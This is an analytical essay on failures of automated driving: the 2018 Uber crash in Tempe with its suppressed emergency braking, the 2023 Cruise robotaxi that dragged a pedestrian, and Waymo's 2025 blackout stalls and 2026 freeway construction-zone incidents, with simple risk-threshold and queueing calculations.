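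A driver who feels the pedal push back also has time to look at the road and the speedometer and decide to override the speed assistance, perhaps to finish overtaking a truck. Canceling emergency braking that lasts one second is not practical. Switching off speed assistance is also less dangerous at any one moment, because the driver can still slow down, whereas a driver who has missed a stopped car ahead may have only the automatic brakes left. Over a year of driving, the effect on speeds depends on how many people leave the system on, and frequent misreadings of the limit would give them a reason to switch it off.

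## The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018: braking held back to avoid false alarms

Uber switched off emergency braking in the whole fleet of Volvo XC90s in which it tested its automated driving system. On the night of March 18, 2018, one of them struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Uber's system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it never braked hard.

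### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings. This timeline comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
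|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 72 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Traveling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and traveling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Traveling along the left lane |
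| 1.5 | 70 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's path; system recognizes an emergency but suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 | | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle in a lane. But whenever the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's past positions, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software alternately treated her as something standing in the next lane and something traveling along it, neither of which would have been in the car's way.

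By default, the software did not predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from the person's movement, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Uber knew that people crossed this way. Its training course prepared operators for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

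### Three limits on braking

When the system recognized the emergency, the car was about 22 meters from Herzberg. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required deceleration that exceeded 7 meters per second squared (0.71 g) or built up faster than 5 meters per second cubed. In an emergency, the system held back its planned braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. During that second, the system checked the hazard and calculated another path, and the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began.

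Uber was concerned that its system, which was still in development, would make the car perform extreme maneuvers unnecessarily. Other vehicles had rear-ended its self-driving test cars 25 times in the previous year and a half, although that count doesn't show how many of the cars had braked needlessly. The NTSB accepted that a brief pause may be technically reasonable, but it was more troubled by the pause combined with what came next.

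If braking within Uber's limits could still prevent the collision after the one-second pause, the car braked up to those limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. Uber had not designed the car to brake hard only to make an impact less severe, because the company relied on the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency. Concern about false activations is a weak argument for not braking hard at that point, because the system had already spent a second checking the hazard and the evidence of danger was at its strongest.

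The collision was also "unavoidable" only under Uber's own limits. Tempe police found that the car could decelerate at 0.92 g on that road. With full braking from the first instant, it would have stopped in about 21 meters, roughly the distance it had left. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car would probably still have hit Herzberg, but at a much lower speed.

Removing the one-second pause alone would have achieved less. Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up meant that a car needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to 7 meters per second squared. This car was already slowing a little for a right turn, so it would have reached that level at about the moment of impact. By a rough calculation, it would have hit Herzberg at about 50 km/h instead of 63.

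The third limit was that Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking worked when a person drove the car but switched off when Uber's system took over. Volvo and Uber gave two reasons for this. Their radars operated on the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The Volvo's brake module also could not decide which command to follow if both systems ordered emergency braking. No federal standard then required either Volvo function, so Uber broke no vehicle safety rule by turning them off.

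### What Volvo's system would have done

Volvo simulated the crash with its own system switched on. Because nobody knew Herzberg's exact movements, it ran 20 variations of her walking speed and angle. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before it. If the driver did not react, the car still avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 16 km/h.

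These results come from the manufacturer and assume that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also traveling at about 70 km/h, the top of the range in which Volvo's pedestrian braking was meant to work. But Thatcham Research, an independent British testing organization, repeated the scenario on a track with the same model and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

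Volvo's system would have begun braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's system recognized the emergency. Most of the difference in outcome therefore came from Uber's system waiting for a person to intervene instead of braking at once.

### The person in the driver's seat

Uber required operators to watch the road with their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake pedal. A camera inside the car showed that during the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes, the final time from about six seconds until one second before the impact.

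Vasquez told investigators that she had been monitoring the tablet used to log events, but it recorded no interaction at that time. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The NTSB calculated that such an operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. It was dark, but streetlights lit the road, and in a later test a police officer could see a person standing near the median from 194 meters away.

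How much a system should hold back depends on how often the operator prevents the harm. If the operator does so in a fraction r of real emergencies, the expected harm from holding back is p(1 − r)M, and the threshold for automatic braking becomes F / (F + (1 − r)M). With the earlier example's values of 100 for a miss and 10 for a needless intervention, an operator who succeeds 99 percent of the time raises the threshold from 9 to 91 percent, and the car should nearly always leave the braking to the person. An operator who looks away 34 percent of the time can prevent the harm in at most about 66 percent of sudden emergencies, even with perfect reactions otherwise. At a 66 percent success rate, the threshold is only 23 percent.

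Uber had reason to doubt that its operators were close to 99 percent. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it reviewed some videos from the cameras inside its cars and found 18 operators who had broken its phone rule. It fired nine of them and retrained the other nine. But the reviews were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash.

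About five months earlier, Uber had also removed the second operator from each car, who had logged events from the passenger seat. Uber considered the new tablet simple enough for one person to do both jobs, and the change let it run more cars. As a result, nobody else was in the car to notice that the driver was looking at a phone.

### How well people supervise automated driving

Nineteen minutes before the crash, the system had sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and Vasquez took control three seconds later. That is close to the mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds across 520 cases that Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) cite in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles. Takeover time in these studies runs from the request to take over until the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. The averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69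 to 19.79 seconds.

Uber's emergency alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact. Even an alert a second earlier, when the system began holding back braking (action suppression), would have been too late for a driver with an average response time. In the track and road scenarios of *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two partially automated cars also issued takeover requests very late, only about half a second before they left their lane.

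In partial (Level 2) automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver must watch the road. Uber was aiming for a higher level, but its operators had much the same job as a Level 2 driver, so research on Level 2 is a reasonable guide. A driver who is watching the road can take over without an alert, and many do. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. They examined 2,031 in which the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5 percent of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the takeover.

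Some of this is expected, since a gap keeps shrinking until the brakes take effect. But all of these drivers had taken over, and the low point still came more than a second later. In Tempe, the system recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact.

Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, studied conditions closer to those in Tempe. They tested 48 drivers on a simulated city street, by day and after dark, with and without automation. Pedestrians and oncoming cars sometimes crossed the driver's path and sometimes stopped short. The researchers told participants that the automation could not detect hazards. Most people reacted before a potential hazard became a real one when driving manually, but they were more likely to wait until it had when using automation. Drivers also took longer to notice hazards after dark.

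Drivers can become worse at supervising automation as they get used to it. In an on-road experiment, the AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* found signs that drivers at first paid more attention with Level 2 automation than without it. After they had used it for six to eight weeks, their attention had fallen, at least on undemanding roads. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, a four-week field trial with 29 people, found that in the last two weeks drivers were more likely to be distracted or drive hands-free with automation than without it. The pattern varied between groups, and one group was often distracted from the start. Vasquez had completed the Tempe route 73 times in autonomous mode.

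Cameras that track the driver's gaze are the usual remedy. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, tested such a system in a simulator with 45 people, who each supervised five 25-minute city drives. It warned them if they looked away for more than 5 seconds at a stretch or for 10 seconds in total within a 30-second period. When the automation failed without warning, the researchers still saw so many critical responses that they called the behavior alarming. People monitored and intervened better if the automation had previously reached its limits and prompted them to take over. Supervisors have little reason to keep watching a car that rarely needs help, which fits Bainbridge's argument about operators who seldom intervene.

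The five-second limit would hardly have helped with Vasquez's last look at the console, which lasted about five seconds. She might have exceeded the cumulative limit earlier, since 34 percent of 30 seconds is just over 10 seconds. Most of this research concerns ordinary drivers, many of them in simulators, but Uber paid its operators to watch and trained them for at least three weeks. Training and pay should make a difference, though the 18 phone violations suggest they were not enough.

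### Blame, regulation and repairs

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's test division had no safety department and no dedicated safety manager. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, possibly with her judgment impaired by methamphetamine, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

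Arizona had also relied on the human fallback. Companies had to declare in writing that their cars could reach a minimal risk condition if they tested them with nobody inside, but no declaration was required if an operator was in the car. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but by November 2019 the state had not changed its requirements for other companies. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit an application with a plan for managing inattentive operators, and have experts review it before granting a permit. It also urged NHTSA to make voluntary safety assessments mandatory and to evaluate them.

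Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to BusinessLIVE (2023). *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, questions whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. That is a fair objection to an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, but a weaker defense of Vasquez, who would have had at least two seconds if she had been watching the road.

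Uber resumed testing in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 40 km/h. It put two operators in each car again and installed a camera that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. The software now kept an object's past positions when its classification changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

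Uber also removed or relaxed all three limits on emergency braking. It shortened action suppression in steps and then dropped it, let the car brake hard to lessen an impact, and quadrupled the limit on how fast braking could build up. Volvo's system stayed on because Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command takes priority. The companies resolved the conflict between the two systems within nine months.

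Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it stopped suppressing braking. That result applies only up to 40 km/h, where a car can wait longer before braking than at the 72 km/h the Uber car reached in Tempe.

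## The Cruise accident of 2023: pulling over with a pedestrian under the car

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran robotaxis in San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped with her underneath. The car then pulled over to clear the road, as Cruise had programmed it to do after some collisions. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 meters) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with severe injuries.

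Uber's car in Tempe had held back its braking so that the person on board could handle the emergency. Cruise's car had no operator on board, and its human backup was a remote assistance center in Arizona, whose staff connected after the car had started moving again.

### Where a driverless car goes when it cannot continue

The term "minimal risk condition" comes from J3016, the document in which the engineering association SAE defines the levels of driving automation. According to the definition in the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), the purpose of the stop is "to reduce the risk of a crash". At levels 4 and 5, the two highest, the car must reach this condition without a human driver (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2022).

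The word "minimal" overstates the requirement, because the stop need not be the safest one available. Britain's standards body, BSI, changed its own definition of the term within months, as its *Minimal risk condition* (2020) shows. In January 2020 it defined a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised", and by June a stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Both versions, like SAE's, concern crashes that might still happen, so a car that stops at the curb with somebody trapped under it can satisfy all three.

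ISO's international standard *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sorts stopping maneuvers into types, the simplest being a straight stop and a stop within the lane. The car is meant to choose among them according to the situation.

United Nations rules have dealt with this in two steps. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, where a driver stays in the seat to take over on request and the car stops itself if the driver does not respond. The new Regulation 185, which the UN's vehicle forum approved on June 24, 2026, covers cars with no driver. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives the member countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

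The forum approved identical rules under a second agreement, whose members include the United States, China and Canada. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries in the first agreement will accept one another's approvals, but those in the second will not have to. The rules will bind American carmakers only if the government writes them into national law. The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

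Regulation 185 uses the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". According to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, the rules require a car to bring itself to this condition if its fallback user doesn't respond to a request to take over. A system without a fallback user must always do this alone.

The regulation largely lets the manufacturer choose how the car stops. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* explains that the requirements set out when a car must reach the condition, but not how or where. The car should be fully stopped with the parking brake on, and it could be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) adds that a car leaving the operating conditions it was designed for must aim for a safe location, whether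 or not it has a fallback user.

Countries are still working out how far a user may override the system. In autumn 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European safety group proposed several changes, which GlobalAutoRegs summarizes. Under these proposals, a car designed to drive without a fallback user would start handing over control only if it determined that the user was available to drive. It would give up control gradually and could take it back if the user was not controlling the car safely. The sponsors worry that people could misread the current text as requiring the car to start a handover whenever a user asks. The question hardly arises in an empty robotaxi, which has no user to make the request.

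### The approach to the crosswalk

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its conduct and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) combined their reports into a single timeline. He advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible, because the company wanted its permits back. The Exponent report is also heavily redacted in places.

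The Cruise car and the Nissan started side by side when their light turned green. On the far side of the intersection, the woman entered the crosswalk against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane in 2.6 seconds. During that time the car sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h because its software correctly predicted that she would be out of the lane before the car arrived. But California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and a slower car would have had more time to respond to what happened next.

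Oncoming traffic blocked the woman, and she stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Cruise car's software was tracking both her and the Nissan. At 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, their predicted paths were consistent with a collision, but the software didn't account for that possibility. The Nissan struck her at 35 km/h, in full view of the Cruise car's camera. The Cruise car kept its speed for another second and then accelerated gently.

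The pedestrian entered the Cruise car's lane about 6.5 meters ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before impact. Exponent calculated that braking at that instant would have avoided contact completely, even allowing for the delay in the brakes, which is hard to reconcile with Cruise's statement that the car "unavoidably struck her". At 0.9 g, a car doing 30 km/h stops in just under 4 meters. The Cruise car sent its braking command a quarter of a second before impact and had slowed by less than 1 km/h when it hit her. A human driver could not have reacted in time either, but Cruise, like the industry generally, had argued for driverless cars partly on the grounds that they react faster than people.

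### The next nine seconds

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits the woman at 30 km/h; the software classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| Within 5 | Remote assistance staff connect to the car's video and audio |
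| 5.8 | The wheel slip puts the car into a degraded mode, and it begins to slow down |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest with a tire on at least one of her legs |

Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop and stay there after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact.

Pulling over makes sense after an ordinary side impact. If another car scrapes a robotaxi's door, there is probably nobody underneath, and the robotaxi can still drive. Staying put would expose both cars to traffic from behind and might block a fire truck. Human drivers also usually move to the curb after such a scrape before getting out to look at the damage.

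The car responded wrongly because its software misidentified the type of collision. The software inferred the type from where it had tracked nearby objects just before impact. It had last correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact, when she was so close that the car's body hid much of her from its laser scanners. An error in the car's map also contributed to the wrong response. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not recognize this and tried to find one.

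But the diagnosis was uncertain, and the software had evidence against it. The car had braked because something in the road ahead might be a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. Two seconds later, that possibility no longer affected what the car did. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a left-side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but didn't classify them as part of a person.

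The two possible mistakes also differ greatly in severity, since an emergency stop after a side impact holds up traffic, while pulling over after running someone down can kill them. A car that can't tell which kind of crash it has had should therefore act as if it has had the more dangerous one, unless stopping is itself very dangerous. Cruise's software instead acted on the single most likely diagnosis.

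The car could have gone much farther, because Cruise had programmed it to travel up to 100 feet (30 meters) when pulling over. According to software engineer Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, it stopped early because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg, so the wheels were turning at different speeds. The software then made a second wrong diagnosis, that a speed sensor had failed, and stopped the car.

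### Whether the car should have waited

Koopman also argues that designers cannot foresee every crash, so a car that follows a fixed routine to its "minimal risk condition" will sometimes make things worse. The Cruise car stood still for a twentieth of a second, which was too short for anyone to check anything. He recommends that cars wait briefly for remote assistance after any detected collision. In another paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman concludes that waiting for remote confirmation or keeping a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging entirely.

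The usual reply is that a car stopped in a live lane also gets people hurt, because drivers behind may not see it in time and it can obstruct an ambulance. Koopman accepts that a robotaxi should normally leave the traffic lanes quickly. San Francisco officials had complained for months about Cruise cars that blocked traffic and got in the way of emergency crews, and in August 2023 a long line of them came to a standstill in the North Beach district. Koopman suspects that this criticism pushed Cruise toward moving its cars as soon as possible, though he offers no direct evidence from inside the company.

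A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Let q be the probability that somebody is under or against the car after a collision, D the harm from moving in that case, and W the average harm from waiting in the lane until someone has checked. Moving costs qD on average, so waiting is better when

q > W / D.

If dragging a person does 100 units of harm and waiting does 1, the car should wait whenever the probability that someone is under it exceeds 1 percent. If waiting does 20 units of harm, perhaps because the car has stopped on a dark freeway, the threshold is 20 percent. Neither Koopman nor Cruise's investigators give a figure for the harm from waiting, but this car was on a city street with a limit of 40 km/h. It had just hit something that its software had treated as a possible person, so the probability must have been far above 1 percent.

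The wait could also have been short. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact. One later reported seeing the woman "flung onto hood of AV" and hearing the bumps. If the car had still been where it first stopped, they would have had a good chance of keeping it there.

It is less certain how much they would have done with that chance. The same center apparently described the accident to Cruise as a minor collision. A bystander called the emergency services, and there is no sign that the center's staff did. A remote assistant is also a human fallback, and has to understand a confusing scene from a few seconds of delayed video.

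Koopman also sets the stricter condition that the car should not move at all until the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be under it, is unambiguous. This would be difficult to meet with Cruise's sensors, which could not see properly beneath the car. Taken literally, the condition might leave robotaxis standing in traffic after harmless scrapes until somebody came to check. Many Waymo cars in San Francisco have since caused problems by stopping at the same time to wait for remote staff. The brief wait after a collision is easier to defend, because collisions are rare and a person's life may depend on the answer.

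### What the new UN rules would change

Regulation 185's rules on what a car may do after a collision mainly concern the car's own condition. Another proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would clarify that the regulation makes an exception when the car needs to move before anyone can verify the operational state of its automated driving system. It would also clarify that a road safety agent may be permitted to drive the car manually.

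Such a check would probably not have stopped the Cruise car. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so everything would have appeared to be working. The problem was that the car had not determined where the woman was.

The regulation's general standard fits the accident better. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports that an automated system must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Exponent acknowledged that an alert and attentive driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. An approval authority could hold a manufacturer to that standard, but it would have to think of the scenario beforehand, and Cruise employees called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through this kind of impact an "insane hypothetical".

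Reporting after approval is meant to catch what the authorities miss, but SAE's *ADS* (2026) points out that manufacturers must report a failure to reach the mitigated risk condition, not a case in which the car reaches it in an unsafe place or gets into conflicts on the way. The Cruise car did reach a stable stop. The authorities would presumably still have learned of the accident because of the injury, but they might never learn of a pull-over that narrowly missed somebody.

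In the United States, NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on post-crash behavior and remote assistance.

### What Cruise left out, and the end of the service

By the morning after the accident, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. In briefings that day, Cruise played or tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging. Connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the video properly in three of the meetings, including those with NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. City officials, who saw the video without interruptions that afternoon, noticed the dragging and asked questions. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA didn't mention it, and journalists saw a video that ended before the car started to pull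 over.

Quinn Emanuel blamed Cruise's incomplete disclosure on poor leadership, a hostile attitude toward regulators and a fixation on proving that the Nissan had caused the accident. It did not find that the evidence established an intent to deceive. Koopman argues that the incomplete disclosure, more than the accident, eventually forced Cruise to shut down its operations.

The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. Cruise then stopped operating its cars nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles to change their software. Its chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24 percent of its workforce. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding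 the robotaxi business in December 2024.

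## Waymo in San Francisco: stopping to ask for help, and police who could not stop the car

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company and the leader in the American market, had programmed its cars to stop and request human help in uncertain situations, whereas Cruise's car moved before anyone had looked underneath it. On December 20, 2025, a power failure in San Francisco caused so many requests at once that the staff could not keep up, and cars stood in intersections with their hazard lights on. In 2026, Waymo cars also drove into closed construction zones on freeways, and one tried to get past police who were holding back traffic.

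### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

Waymo's remote assistance staff answer questions from the cars but do not drive them. The car's software can use or reject each answer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 staff are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that only the US-based Event Response Team could move a stopped car.

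One agent can serve 43 cars because the cars normally run into difficulties at different times. If many cars need help at once, some will have to wait for an agent.

The advice can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven companies, describes a Waymo car that, after an agent gave it incorrect information, illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. Waymo had told the senator that its software can reject bad suggestions, but it did not do so in this case.

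### The blackout of December 20

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers learn to do. But before crossing, the car sometimes sent an agent a request for confirmation and waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

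For several hours the checks caused little trouble. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities. Requests surged at about 5 p.m., according to the company's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services (Waymo, 2026). At 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended rides and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96 percent of these stops the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it.

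Waymo points out that some of the stops were caused by jammed traffic, not signals. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, the cars would have made more than three-quarters of the 7,000 crossings without a two-minute stop. The software could handle the intersections most of the time, but the cars still contributed to the gridlock.

### How the queue grows

Waymo has not published how many requests came in or how many agents answered them, so the numbers below are illustrative. If ten agents each took 30 seconds per request, they could answer 20 requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, waits would be short and any small backlog would soon clear.

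Now suppose the blackout raises demand to 25 a minute. The agents are only slightly overloaded, but the backlog grows by five cars every minute. After 20 minutes 100 cars are waiting, and since the agents clear 20 a minute, a car that joins the queue then will wait five minutes. If requests arrive at rate λ and the staff can answer c per minute, the wait after t minutes of overload is

(λ/c − 1) × t.

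When demand is 25 percent above capacity, each new car waits a quarter of the time since the overload began. After 55 minutes, roughly the time between Waymo's surge and its suspension of rides, 275 cars are waiting, and the newest of them will wait nearly 14 minutes.

If requests for help drop back to 15 a minute after the surge, the agents shrink the backlog by only five cars a minute and need another 55 minutes to clear it. This may help explain why San Francisco received more reports of stuck cars between 6 and 8 p.m. than at any other time that day, although Waymo had already stopped taking passengers.

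A real queue cannot grow forever, because a car that is already waiting sends no new questions. But waiting cars also obstruct others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that pictures from that evening show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, staff have to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats every car as a separate case. Smith suspects that poor sorting of requests can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone would, though he says this is speculation about Waymo.

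Waymo's cars waited until an agent dealt with their request. The flaw in this rule was that it was designed for short waits but also applied to very long ones. Under the threshold used for the Cruise car, a car should ask for help only if the chance of a bad crossing is greater than the harm from waiting divided by the harm from moving. Suppose a bad crossing does 100 units of harm and each minute stopped in an intersection does 1. If an agent answers in ten seconds, the car should ask when the chance of a bad crossing is above about 0.17 percent. If the answer takes 14 minutes, it should ask only when that chance is above 14 percent.

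Waymo could have limited how long a car waits for help, after which the car would cross as it would at any four-way stop or pull out of the lane. Smith argues that there should be a minimum standard for where a driverless car may stop. If a car pauses in a live lane in a way that a human driver would not, he thinks it arguably belongs at Level 3, a lower level of automation that still relies on a person.

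### An ambulance, a fire and a hotline on hold

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which SFMTA wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The city thinks this is an undercount because staff were busy with the emergency, and acknowledges that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

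A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance that dispatchers had sent out at 5:14 p.m. Staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At a fire near Grant Avenue, a car blocked the street completely, and a dispatcher was still on hold 21 minutes after the city first told the companies to avoid the area. Another car held up a city transit vehicle for 41 minutes.

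Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline that afternoon and evening and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo said at a later city hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed its answers to the hotline. The emergency services therefore lost their means of getting a car moved when the most cars needed moving. The mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive.

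More agents would not have prevented all of these problems. Firefighters had to move a Waymo car out of the way at the burning substation soon after 2:20 p.m., more than two hours before the surge. In June 2025, dispatchers had spent 38 minutes on five hotline calls without getting an effective response, until the mayor sent a text message.

### Waymo's fix and the next earthquake

Waymo now marks a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and reduces the number of confirmation requests. It also alerts managers when requests about dead signals suddenly increase, so they can act sooner. In the example, the first change lowers λ and the second shortens t. A small excess of demand is enough to start a queue, so a modest reduction in requests could make a large difference.

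Both changes are specific to dark traffic signals. An earthquake could also bring blocked roads, gas leaks and crowds on foot, and a car can't handle any of these by treating the intersection as a four-way stop. If the earthquake took down the mobile network, extra staff would not help because the cars could not reach them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that experts at first suspected a loss of cellular service, though Waymo later blamed the volume of requests.

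Koopman told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's trouble during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, he argued that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wanted the federal government to regulate remote operations and require a backup for them. Koopman and Cummings would both add permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size. The city asked the state to require companies to write emergency plans and test them in exercises with local agencies.

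Waymo told the commission that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issue for the rulemaking. The company has a team of incident managers on duty around the clock, and it called the situation a novel challenge. Novelty is hard to accept as a reason for leaving planning to the company, because although this combination of events may have been new, Cummings is right that California often loses power.

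### Construction zones and a traffic break

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Trouble with construction zones began within six months.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Event |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Phoenix | In six incidents, cars pass ramp closure signs and enter construction zones |
| May 18 | San Francisco Bay Area | Seven cars drive between cones into lanes under construction |
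| November 5 | US 101 near Burlingame | Three cars enter an active construction closure |
| November 6 | Interstate 280, San Francisco | A car tries to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that are holding back traffic |

Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, told CBS News that the car sped up among the construction signs and that police chased it (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

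Waymo stopped freeway rides in May and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes. The software sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case, the car avoided one danger by driving between the cones and toward road workers, which could be far more dangerous.

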